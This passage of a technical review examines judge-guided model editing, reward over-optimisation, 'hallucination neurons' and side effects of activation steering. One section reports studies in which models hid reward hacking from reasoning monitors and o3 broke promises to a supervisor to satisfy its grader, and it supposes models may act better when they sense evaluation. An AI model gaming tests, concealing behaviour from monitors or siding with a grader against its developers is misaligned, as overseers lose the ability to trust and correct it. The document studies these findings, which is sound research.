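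Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the preferences and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each smaller model, they measured the best true score that optimisation could reach. That score grew roughly in line with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln *M*) by only about 40%.

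The researchers compare the process to picking the best of many normally distributed random draws using noisy comparisons, which is close to the example with three kinds of effect. The pattern also held, though a little less closely, when random noise changed about a third of the labels. But the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the 70-billion-parameter model had a blind spot, because the researchers defined its scores as the truth.

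### Two training results from 2026

Two results from companies' own training runs show what pressure from a grader can do to a language model. Neither involved editing selected components.

To estimate the effect of training a model directly on its written reasoning, Google analysed an existing run in which this had happened. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google looked at reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

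Suppose the run began with 100 hacks, 11 of them silent. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, it ended with 126, about 46 of them silent. Anyone monitoring only the written reasoning would have seen an improvement while the behaviour got worse. Similarly, the judge in the business-plan example can score the assistant as no longer flattering when it has only become calmer.

Google also compared this with a similar run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. In that run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning it. The comparison is weaker evidence that training on the reasoning caused the increase in hacking, since ordinary training can also teach a model to exploit a flawed test.

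The second result is from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what it believes its grader rewards, even when its developers want something else. This is hard to test because a model that follows its developers behaves the same as one that follows its grader whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

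The researchers therefore made the grader's preferences conflict with those of OpenAI's leadership. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. The documents for a second copy reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it.

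| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports, and in harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. Later versions sided more strongly with the grader when the documents described a conflict between the grader and someone else, but little changed across versions when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at learning from documents.

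Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The 78-point difference is hard to dismiss, even though the main evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the researchers needed many attempts to make the method reliable.

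These results apply only partly to editing. When a researcher picks a latent from a list, no training takes place, so the target model doesn't learn anything about the judge. But many target models have already been through reinforcement learning. If such a model behaves better when a grader appears to be present, a judge's test may not show how an edited version behaves in ordinary use.

A search for components that raise a judge's scores could also, by accident, select one that makes the model more attentive to judges. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that steering against a representation of the grader inside Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. If reducing attention to graders can lower a score, increasing it might raise one. This is speculation, but someone could test it by checking whether the winning edit works equally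 well when nothing in the prompt suggests an evaluation.

### Does a short list of candidates protect the edit?

A defender of judge-guided editing might reply that choosing from a fixed list is much safer than training. Gradient training repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction raises the score, so it can lead to exploits that nobody imagined. A researcher who chooses among 100 edits can only pick an exploit already on the list.

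This is largely true. If blind-spot effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, even deliberately choosing the edit with the largest effect would yield only about 10 points from a list of 100, and about 15 from a list of 10,000. Light pressure from a grader can also be useful in training. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor of its reasoning produced more capable and better-aligned agents when there was little optimisation.

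The comparison by Gao and colleagues is a more direct test of the reply, because they used the same kind of reward model for selection and for reinforcement learning. Relative to how much the language model's answers changed, selection both improved the true score and over-optimised faster than reinforcement learning. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at the same score from the small reward model. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the small model's score and the true one, but eventually reached a higher true score than selection.

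Choosing from a short list of edits limits how high the judged gain can go, but it doesn't make a judged gain of 20 points more trustworthy. In the worked example, only 3.6 of the 20 points were real, even though no training took place.

Lists of candidate edits also tend to be longer than they look. A researcher who tries 1,000 latents at 15 strengths has 15,000 candidates, although many will behave similarly. A list is no longer fixed once the researcher uses the judge's scores to decide what to add to it. Doing this repeatedly is a slow form of training, with the researcher making the adjustments.

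Even when only a few edits are tried, the one that is kept can depend on which judge is used. The study of persona vectors in OLMo-3-7B compared only three ways of producing the vector for the evil trait, and the one that scored worst with one judge scored best with another. Trying few edits protects against extreme exploitation of the judge, but it does little to ensure that the judge picks the right edit.

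Selecting answers differs from selecting edits, and Gao and colleagues listed steering a model's output with a smaller model among the forms of optimisation they had yet to explore. A direct test for component edits would take fairly little work. Researchers could prepare 250 edits, have a judge score them all, and repeatedly draw random lists of 10, 50 and 250. For each list, people who hadn't seen the judge's scores would rate new outputs from the model with the judge's top-scoring edit. If their ratings levelled off or fell as the lists grew, while the judge's scores kept rising, the researchers would know roughly how many edits that judge could choose from before longer lists stopped helping.

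## Do the selected components cause the behaviour?

Even with perfect labels and a successful retest, the components a researcher has selected may not be what produces the behaviour. Three different claims are possible about each of the 20 neurons in the business-plan example:

- It predicts flattery, so a classifier can use its activation to detect flattering comments.
- It influences flattery, so changing its activation changes how often the assistant flatters.
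- It is the only source of flattery, so the assistant can't flatter without it and no other neuron could take its place.

A neuron that tracks exclamation marks may predict flattery without influencing it. If fifty neurons each push the assistant towards flattery, any one of them influences it but is not the only source. A recent dispute over "hallucination neurons" shows how easily people confuse predicting a behaviour, influencing it and being its only source. Three groups studied neurons chosen in nearly the same way and got different results when they changed them.

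### Neurons that predict false answers

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons are enough to predict when it will hallucinate. They studied six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and found the neurons as follows.

1. They asked each model trivia questions from a public collection called TriviaQA, ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining to answer.

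2. GPT-4o marked the words in each response that stated the answer, such as the name in "The capital is Canberra".

3. They measured each neuron's contribution to its layer's output. A neuron that adds a vector of length 0.3 to an output of length 10 contributes 0.03. They averaged this over the answer words and, separately, over the other words.

4. They trained a classifier to tell the answer words of false responses from everything else, which included true answers and the surrounding words of both kinds of response. (The paper's formula has these labels the wrong way round, but its text is clear.) A penalty set most of the classifier's weights to zero, and the neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons.

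In Gemma-3-4B, this left about 35 of 348,160 neurons. On new trivia questions, the classifiers were 70 to 84% accurate, 14 to 20 percentage points better than classifiers built on the same number of random neurons. They also did better on biomedical questions. The only exception was on questions about things that don't exist, where the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.1% and the one built on random neurons scored 50.6%.

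To test whether the neurons influence behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured what they call over-compliance: accepting a false premise, following a misleading passage, giving up a correct answer when the user doubts it, and obeying harmful instructions. Compliance generally rose with the factor, by an average of about 3.0 per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points, switching the neurons off would lower compliance by only 2 or 3 points.

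In this study, GPT-4o marked the answer words, scored the tests of false premises and harmful instructions, and compared answers in the test of user doubt when a simple rule couldn't extract them. THUNLP's *H Neurons*, the guide to the study's code, also lets users choose a language model instead of a rule to grade the original trivia answers. The test with misleading passages used only a rule, but that rule counts a model as over-compliant when it answers from the passage it was told to use, which many users would want it to do.

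A bigger limitation is that the researchers compared H-Neurons with random neurons for detection but not for scaling. So the scaling results show that changing these neurons affects behaviour, but not that it has more effect than changing others. None of the four tests measures whether the model makes fewer mistakes on ordinary questions. Gao and colleagues write that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough for effective control.

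### Why a short list of neurons is partly arbitrary

The fourth step uses an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. This produces a short list of neurons, but its selection among neurons that behave alike is almost arbitrary.

Suppose neurons A and B have nearly identical activations, and the classifier must give their shared signal a total weight of 1. That weight could go entirely on A, entirely on B, or half on each. The predictions and the penalty are the same in each case, so chance differences in the data determine which split is chosen. An L2 penalty, which applies to the squares of the weights, would favour an even split, because 0.5² + 0.5² is 0.5 while 1² is 1.

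Suppose the signal is spread over ten groups of five interchangeable neurons, and the L1 classifier keeps one neuron from each group. If the choice within each group is random, two classifiers trained on different samples will share only about two of their ten neurons, although they predict equally well.

Neurons that predict a behaviour equally well can differ in how much they cause it. If neuron A pushes the model towards a false answer and neuron B only responds to A, then B is an excellent detector of the false answer, but editing B won't prevent it. If five equally predictive neurons all contribute equally to the false answer, ablating one removes only a fifth of their combined effect.

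### Five checks on the H-Neurons

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, turned this concern into five checks. They repeated the search for H-Neurons in Gemma-3-4B on three sets of questions (TriviaQA, the biomedical set BioASQ, and the web questions of NQ-Open), and in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model. They graded responses with a rule that looked for the expected answer in the text, instead of using a model judge. As before, they kept only questions where all ten responses were right or all ten were wrong.

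| Check | Warning sign | Result for Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Do the selected neurons have close substitutes? | More than about 30% have a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that wasn't selected | 19 of 22 do |
| Does resampling the data give the same list? | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Does an L2 classifier rank the same neurons highest? | Fewer than half in common | 0 to 25% in common |
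| Does changing them have more effect than changing random neurons from the same layers? | No more effect than random | Slightly more on TriviaQA |
| Do other datasets and models give the same neurons? | Overlap at or near zero | Some pairs share neurons, but no neuron appears for all three datasets |

Overlap here is the number of neurons that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. Two lists of ten with an overlap of 0.47 share about six neurons.

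The selection is therefore not unique, but it isn't random. The lists for trivia and biomedical questions shared four neurons, which would be nearly impossible if they were drawn at random from 348,160. The selected neurons still predicted errors. Cavus and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random wrong answer higher than a random right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing, and 1 is perfect detection. Nine neurons were enough for 0.811 on trivia, and eight for 0.974 on biomedical questions.

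In the fourth check, switching off the selected neurons in Gemma-3-4B lowered its trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. This is a causal effect, but it increased errors. Doubling the neurons' activations didn't reduce errors either, since accuracy was then 49.0%.

Cavus and colleagues conclude that switching off the selected neurons has a larger effect than switching off random ones, but their evidence is weak. Switching off random neurons lowered accuracy to 48.2%, and switching off the selected ones lowered it only one point further. The significance test (p < 0.001) compared the edited model with the unedited one, not with one whose random neurons were switched off. In MedGemma, switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%, while switching off random neurons raised it to 50.4%, a larger change.

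Suppression could have made accuracy worse for three reasons. Cavus and colleagues selected every neuron with a non-zero weight, whereas Gao and colleagues kept only those with positive weights. A neuron with a negative weight is more active when the answer is true, so switching it off might well cause mistakes. The rule for judging answers also counts refusals as wrong. If the edited model said "I don't know" more often, as the theory of over-compliance would predict, its accuracy could fall even while it made fewer false statements. The edit may also have damaged the model's general ability, which Cavus and colleagues didn't test.

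### The same search in law, finance and code

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether neurons found in one area would work in another. They trained classifiers for five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in six areas: general knowledge, law, financial sentiment, science, moral judgment and code flaws. The average AUROC was 0.783 when classifiers were tested in the area they were trained on, but only 0.563 in a different one. Law and science were partial exceptions. Classifiers trained on law scored 0.698 on science, and those trained on science scored 0.722 on law.

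Some classifiers did worse than guessing. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, the one trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions, so the neurons that signalled a wrong answer about code tended to signal a right one about morality. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as interference between different mechanisms. There may be a simpler explanation, since both tasks have two possible answers. If the model says "yes" too often in one task and too rarely in the other, a classifier that only detects "yes" will predict errors in the first and correct answers in the second.

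Cavus and colleagues found better transfer, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868, but all three datasets contain questions with short factual answers. The two results are compatible if the signal transfers between similar kinds of question.

Vaddi and Vaddi tested causation with 200 new questions per area in three of the models. Switching off the H-Neurons changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), or about seven answers out of 3,600. Tripling their activations had a similarly small effect, and changing random neurons had almost none. They conclude that H-Neurons are "diagnostic markers" of hallucination but are too few to control it, probably because the behaviour is spread over many more neurons.

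### What the three results have in common

| Study | What counted as an error | What the researchers changed | Effect of switching the neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | A false answer in all ten samples, with no refusals | Neurons with positive weights in six models | Over-compliance generally falls |
| Cavus and colleagues | No expected answer in any of ten samples, refusals included | Neurons with any non-zero weight in two models | Accuracy falls by 2.4 points in one model and 0.9 in the other |
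| Vaddi and Vaddi | A wrong answer, usually to a question with fixed options | The highest-ranked neurons for each area in three models | Errors rise by 0.2 points, which could be chance |

These results concern different outcomes, so they contradict each other less directly than they seem to. A neuron could make a model more likely to go along with a user without affecting which facts the model can recall. Switching it off might lead the model to question a false premise or say it doesn't know, but wouldn't supply a missing fact. Most of the cross-domain tests required the model to choose from fixed options, so saying it didn't know couldn't have improved the score.

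There is good evidence that these neurons predict errors, at least on questions similar to those used to find them. The evidence that they influence compliance is weaker, because there was no random control. There is little evidence that suppressing them reduces factual errors. The substitutes and unstable lists are strong evidence that hallucination does not come only from these neurons.

A better test would use the same models throughout, compare neurons with positive weights against random ones from the same layers, and count true answers, false answers and refusals separately. It should both suppress and amplify the neurons, because the improvement in *Perturbation Probing* came from amplifying the "sycophancy neurons".

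### Easy to detect, hard to change

A study of medical questions supports the view that the signal is widely spread. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect false answers in four models. Selected neurons did better than random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50, and the difference had disappeared by about 300. In every model, a probe using 500 random neurons came within 0.007 AUROC of the best probe. This fits the original H-Neurons result, where the lists were short enough for selection to matter.

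Steering the selected neurons moved the models' outputs by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, a difference that could be due to chance. Stronger steering didn't make correct answers more likely. None of the 16 comparisons between targeted steering and the controls was statistically significant, but some included fewer than 50 false answers and could have missed a real effect.

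Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging case in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They looked for neurons in Qwen2.5-32B that contribute to errors in academic references. To handle correlated neurons, they combined L1 and L2 penalties, so that similar neurons tend to be selected together. They repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons selected in more than 60% of the runs. With an L1 penalty alone, five interchangeable neurons might each be selected in a fifth of the runs, and this rule would drop them all. When the researchers shuffled the labels, no neuron met the 60% threshold.

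Switching off the neurons for titles raised title accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8%, and switching off those for authors raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%. Random ablation lowered accuracy on all five parts of a reference. This is what a successful edit should look like, but the evidence is thin:

- Each condition covered only about 100 references, so the gain for titles amounts to six or seven of them. The overall advantage over random neurons narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.062).
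- The method didn't work for every part. Switching off the neurons for publication venues lowered venue accuracy from 41.2% to 35.1%, and the equivalent edit for years lowered year accuracy by two points.
- The effects weren't specific. Switching off the year neurons raised author accuracy to 23.2%, almost as much as switching off the author neurons.

Amplification had a much larger effect. Multiplying the title neurons' activations by four cut accuracy to 4.7% on titles, zero on authors and 2.4% on digital identifiers. This looks more like a general breakdown than control over titles. The researchers didn't amplify random neurons for comparison.

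### How the rest of the model can compensate

An ablation can also have little or no effect on a behaviour that the component helps to produce. Suppose component A adds 4 to the score for a flattering reply, and a later component C adds 1. If C adds 4 when A's contribution is missing, ablating A lowers the total only from 5 to 4, so A looks a quarter as important as it is. McGrath and colleagues described this compensation, which researchers call self-repair.

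Simple redundancy has a similar result, even when no component changes its response. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied an unusually clean case, in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign in a long calculation and does the rest correctly. They applied the same method to five models and two kinds of problem, determinants and integration by parts. In every model, most of the wrong signs were decided in the last quarter of the layers.

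They then subtracted a direction associated with the sign from the residual stream. In Llama-3.3-70B, this reversed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in integration problems they hadn't used to find the direction, and random directions had no such effect. Across the ten combinations of model and problem, the success rate ranged from 4% to 93%. The subtraction had little effect on Phi-4, although its sign decisions were at least as easy to locate as the other models'.

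The reason seems to be redundancy. In Phi-4, about 15 layers contribute to the sign, and the chosen sign typically leads the alternative by 17.8 logits (the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities). An edit that reduces the lead by 5 logits would reverse a decision with a lead of 4, but would leave a typical Phi-4 decision with a lead of 12.8.

In Qwen2.5-72B, by contrast, two late layers push towards a minus sign whatever the right answer is, and a layer between them counteracts them when the model is going to write a plus. Ablating this "rescue" layer could cause wrong minus signs, even though the push towards minus comes from the other two. Someone who saw only the result of the ablation might think the layer's function was to get signs right in general.

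In most of the models, the layers that write the wrong signs also write the right ones, so subtracting the direction reversed correct minus signs too. The direction controls which sign appears, not whether that sign is correct. The same may be true of some components that judges help select, such as neurons in the business-plan assistant that also contribute to ordinary encouragement.

### Finding a fact and editing it

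Work on factual knowledge had already cast doubt on the assumption that the best place to edit is where the behaviour is located. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had learned.

Causal tracing is a method for locating a fact in a model. The researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds noise to the words "Space Needle", which sharply lowers the probability of "Seattle". The researcher then restores the original activations in a few layers at a time. The layers whose restoration makes "Seattle" likely again appear to hold the fact.

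Hase and colleagues then edited the weights of one layer at a time to insert a false answer, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that layer. At the layer that the editing method normally uses, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most others it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, because some layers are easier to edit than others, whichever fact is involved. Adding the tracing result raised the figure only to 94.8%.

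Hase and colleagues' edits worked well on average at every layer they tried except the last. A successful edit at a located site doesn't show that the site is necessary or the best choice, because the same edit might have worked elsewhere. When they changed the editing task to resemble causal tracing more closely, tracing results did become related to editing success, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

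The mismatch may arise because a layer's activations can be important when they only carry information from elsewhere in the model. *Weight Patching* (2026) warns that, for this reason, important activations don't show that the layer's own weights implement an ability. It proposes transferring weights instead of activations to find where the ability originates.

Knowing which layers cause a behaviour can still be useful. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trained AI agents on an overseer's corrections, either across the whole model or only in the layers that earlier tests had identified as causal. In a Qwen model, training only those layers changed 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. It left the overseer with a slightly higher burden (0.225 compared with 0.205) but did less harm to behaviour that was already good. Results varied across the five model families, and two rules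 for predicting when training only those layers would work better failed.

A small trial edit may predict the effects of a stronger edit better than the location of the information does. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, steered a small Qwen model on 3,000 questions and tried to predict which edits would favour the intended answer without damaging related knowledge or general ability. Measures of where the information was added little to the predictions. The most useful evidence was the model's response to a weak edit, at strength 0.1, which helped predict the effects of edits at 0.25 and 0.5. In three models, predictions using this response had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.83 on new questions.

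Successful edits were rare in the main experiment. The best type of direction had the intended effect at some strength for 13.1% of questions, compared with 9.5% for random directions. The experiment also measured only the model's preference between two fixed answers, not what it would write freely. Even so, a trial of this kind is easy to run. Before halving the output of the 20 neurons in the business-plan assistant, the researcher could reduce it by 5% and check whether a fixed flattering comment becomes less likely relative to an honest one about the same plan.

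## What else changes when an edit is applied?

An edit aimed at flattery can also change the assistant's arithmetic, its patience with upset users and its refusal of dangerous requests. A weak trial edit can show whether turning down 20 neurons makes a flattering comment less likely, but it can't show these other effects.

### Why an edit spreads

Some components do several jobs, like the neurons that contribute to both flattery and ordinary encouragement.

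Features' directions also overlap, because a model represents far more features than its vectors have entries, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. This crowding is called superposition. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, give it as the reason that steering for a harmless purpose can affect refusals.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn the idea into a measurement. If *f* is a feature's direction, with length 1, then

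change in the feature = *f* · (new activations − old activations)

Collateral damage is the average squared change across all features except the target. Suppose an edit adds 4 units along some direction. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so an unrelated feature moves by about 0.06 units. But features tend to form clusters, and a feature in the target's cluster might have a cosine of 0.3 and move by 1.2 units. Because the changes are squared, that feature adds as much collateral damage as about 370 unrelated ones.

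In Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations between collateral damage and accuracy on six benchmarks were below −0.9. This doesn't prove that one causes the other, because stronger steering could independently raise the damage and lower accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues also propose a steering method that minimizes weighted damage while reaching the desired match with the target direction. The weights come from the model's activations on a sample of text, so the method mainly protects what the model uses often or strongly in that sample. If the sample contains few dangerous requests, the method will probably do little to protect refusals.

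Finally, each layer after the edit can amplify the change, cancel it or turn it into something else. Two directions that look unrelated at layer 16 may therefore affect the same behaviour in the model's output.

### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

Researchers usually check for side effects with a few tests they choose. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) instead measured how steering Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B for each of 67 behaviours affected all the others. The behaviours include using analogies, showing empathy, adding security checks to code and refusing borderline requests. The researchers computed a difference of means for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts.

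A side effect is visible only on prompts where the affected behaviour can occur. A request to fix a Python function won't show that a model has become less patient with angry customers. The researchers therefore used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about documents, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. They steered each of 67 behaviours at five strengths, within the range where the text stayed coherent, and sampled four answers per prompt at each strength. This produced about 128,000 answers per model (67 × 96 × 5 × 4). A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

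For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased. The size of the side effect is the average slope multiplied by the width of the strength range. If steering for thoroughness moves the empathy score from 2.0 at the lowest strength to 2.3 at the highest, its effect on empathy is +0.3. The results form a matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. The researchers kept only the rows for directions that reliably changed their own behaviour, and corrected their significance tests for the thousands of comparisons.

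| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions that worked | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs of behaviours with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Side effects per edit, on average | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size of a significant side effect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variation that cosine similarity explains, at best | 22% | 23% | 19% |

Most side effects were small, but the strongest on Gemma-3-4B exceeded one point. The number of side effects also varied widely between edits. On that model, steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering for the detection of harmful intent changed only nine. In a small check, random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

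One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. It ranges from volunteering suggestions, giving examples and building up explanations to giving short, punchy answers. Many edits move a model along this range, whatever their purpose. On unsteered answers, the leading pattern explained only 9 to 10% of the variation, which suggests that the 64% pattern was not created by a judge confusing similar rubrics. Length alone explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects.

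An edit against flattery could easily make a model terser, since warm comments are often longer than curt ones. The judge would rate the comments as less flattering, but founders would also get less explanation of what is wrong with their plans. Checking for terseness isn't enough, because about half of the individual side effects came mostly from something else, as did most of the effect on safety behaviours in the two Gemma models.

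### Why similarity is a poor warning

As a precaution, researchers often compare a new steering direction with the direction for something they want to protect. If the two have low cosine similarity, the edit seems safe.

The side effects of steering often depend on which of two behaviours is steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering for thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering for disclosure of uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps longer answers leave more room for caveats, while answers that devote more space to uncertainty cover less of the topic. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18 to 26% had opposite signs like this. For these pairs, any measure that gives one number per pair, such as cosine similarity, must get one of the two effects wrong.

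Low similarity to a model's refusal direction is weak evidence that an edit is safe. Li and Kasneci cite earlier work in which this similarity predicted how much a steering vector weakened the model's safety. However, Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between the similarity and the effect on refusals in any of their three models. The findings may be compatible, because Ong and colleagues tested ordinary borderline requests and not deliberate attempts to defeat refusals.

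### Forecasting a side effect before the edit

Ong and colleagues then tried to predict side effects without steering at all. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from each model, with the judge's scores and the activations at two layers: the one where they would steer and another four or five layers later. From these they trained two things. A probe for each behaviour predicts the judge's score from the later activations. A linear map, *W*, predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. If *v* is the steering direction and *r* holds the probe's weights, then

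forecast = (*Wv*) · *r*

The map can reverse a prediction. Suppose *v* is (1, 0) and the empathy probe has weights (0.5, −1). Their dot product is 0.5, which suggests that the edit will increase empathy. But if the layers in between turn (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.8), the dot product becomes 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so empathy should fall.

To test the method, the researchers took the 10% of cases with the largest forecasts and checked whether each behaviour moved in the predicted direction. The forecasts were right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases for the three models, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. However, cosine similarity was right in 66%, 75% and 67%, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. Cosine similarity can do this well and still explain little of the matrix, because predicting the direction in the clearest cases is much easier than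 predicting the size of every effect.

The new method ranked the full set of side effects better than raw cosine similarity in all six comparisons, significantly so in five. It also covers behaviours that nobody has managed to steer, since it needs only a probe for them. But the tenth it flagged contained only about a fifth of the largest side effects, so testing is still necessary even when the method predicts no problems.

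The size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour the researchers measured, and much less on which one they steered. Initiative and the use of examples, for instance, changed easily. A list of the behaviours that earlier edits had changed most was better than the forecasts at identifying the largest side effects. A developer who edits the same model repeatedly could keep such a list with little effort.

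### What a correlation of 0.93 between judges shows

All of these results depend on the judge's scores, and so do the forecasts, because the probes were trained on the same scores. Ong and colleagues had a second judge from another company, Qwen-3.6-27B, rescore part of the data. The two judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 across 34,840 scores.

The results therefore don't depend much on one judge's quirks, but judges often make the same mistakes, so this doesn't show that people would give similar scores. The correlation also pools different behaviours. If nearly every answer scores 1 for humour and 3 for clarity, two judges' scores will correlate strongly even if the judges disagree about which answers are clearer.

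The comparison between the judge and a person was much less reassuring. One of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. The rank correlation reached the required 0.70 for only four behaviours: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners and the use of analogies. Across all 15, it ranged from 0.30 to 1.00. A language model drafted the human ratings and the researcher then corrected them, so these figures may overstate the agreement.

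Judges can share the more basic fault of paying too little attention to the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test with 1,000 health conversations in which researchers kept each answer the same but reversed the criterion. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. Two judges that score their general impression of an answer could agree closely on 67 rubrics while following few of them.

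No single pattern explained much of the variation in unsteered answers, which suggests that Ong and colleagues' judge did distinguish between behaviours. The finding that side effects are common is therefore fairly secure. Claims about a particular pair of behaviours are less secure unless people have checked the judge on both.

### Setting a limit on the damage

If side effects are common, a developer might accept an edit only when it stays within a stated limit. SteerScope, the test suite from Yang and colleagues, compares the side effects of different methods. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) uses only one method, the difference of means, and asks how strong the edit can be. The study applies a five-step procedure to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination.

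1. Compute the steering directions from one part of the data.
2. Choose the layer where steering changes the behaviour most, using a second part.
3. Try several strengths at that layer, and measure accuracy on three protected tests: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (common sense).
4. Keep the strength with the largest behavioural gain among those that stay within the limit. If none does, leave the model alone.
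5. Freeze the choice and test it on new questions, with no second attempt.

The limit applies to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval on the worst of the three tests. Suppose an edit appears to lower a model's MMLU score by 1.2 points, but the interval extends to a loss of 2.6 points, and the results on the other two tests are better. The edit would pass a 3-point limit but fail a 1-point limit.

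There were 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction of steering at each limit.

| Limit on accuracy loss | Combinations with a usable edit | Passed both final tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The average gain in the probability of the intended answer hardly shrank on new questions, from 0.125 to 0.124. At the strictest limit, nearly all the failures came from the capability tests, and some of these may be false alarms. If an edit does no harm overall but changes whether 5% of 1,500 answers are correct, the margin of error alone is about 1.1 points, which is enough to fail a 1-point limit. The edits in the final test were also selected partly by luck, since they were the ones that had passed on the first set of questions.

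Raj then tested how the edits chosen under the 3-point limit affected abilities that the limit did not protect. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points on average. This test had only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 combinations. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.63%.

One possible reason for the larger loss in mathematics is that GSM8K requires a worked solution, while the protected tests only require the model to choose between fixed answers. If an edit adds a 1% chance of error at each of ten steps, about 10% of otherwise correct solutions will fail. A 1% chance of error on each question would barely change scores on the protected tests.

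Even the intended effect didn't always carry over to other topics. Raj computed sycophancy directions from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. The edits shifted sycophancy the intended way in 14 of 16 cases, but in Mistral a direction meant to reduce flattery slightly increased it on political questions, as happened with O'Brien and colleagues' edit.

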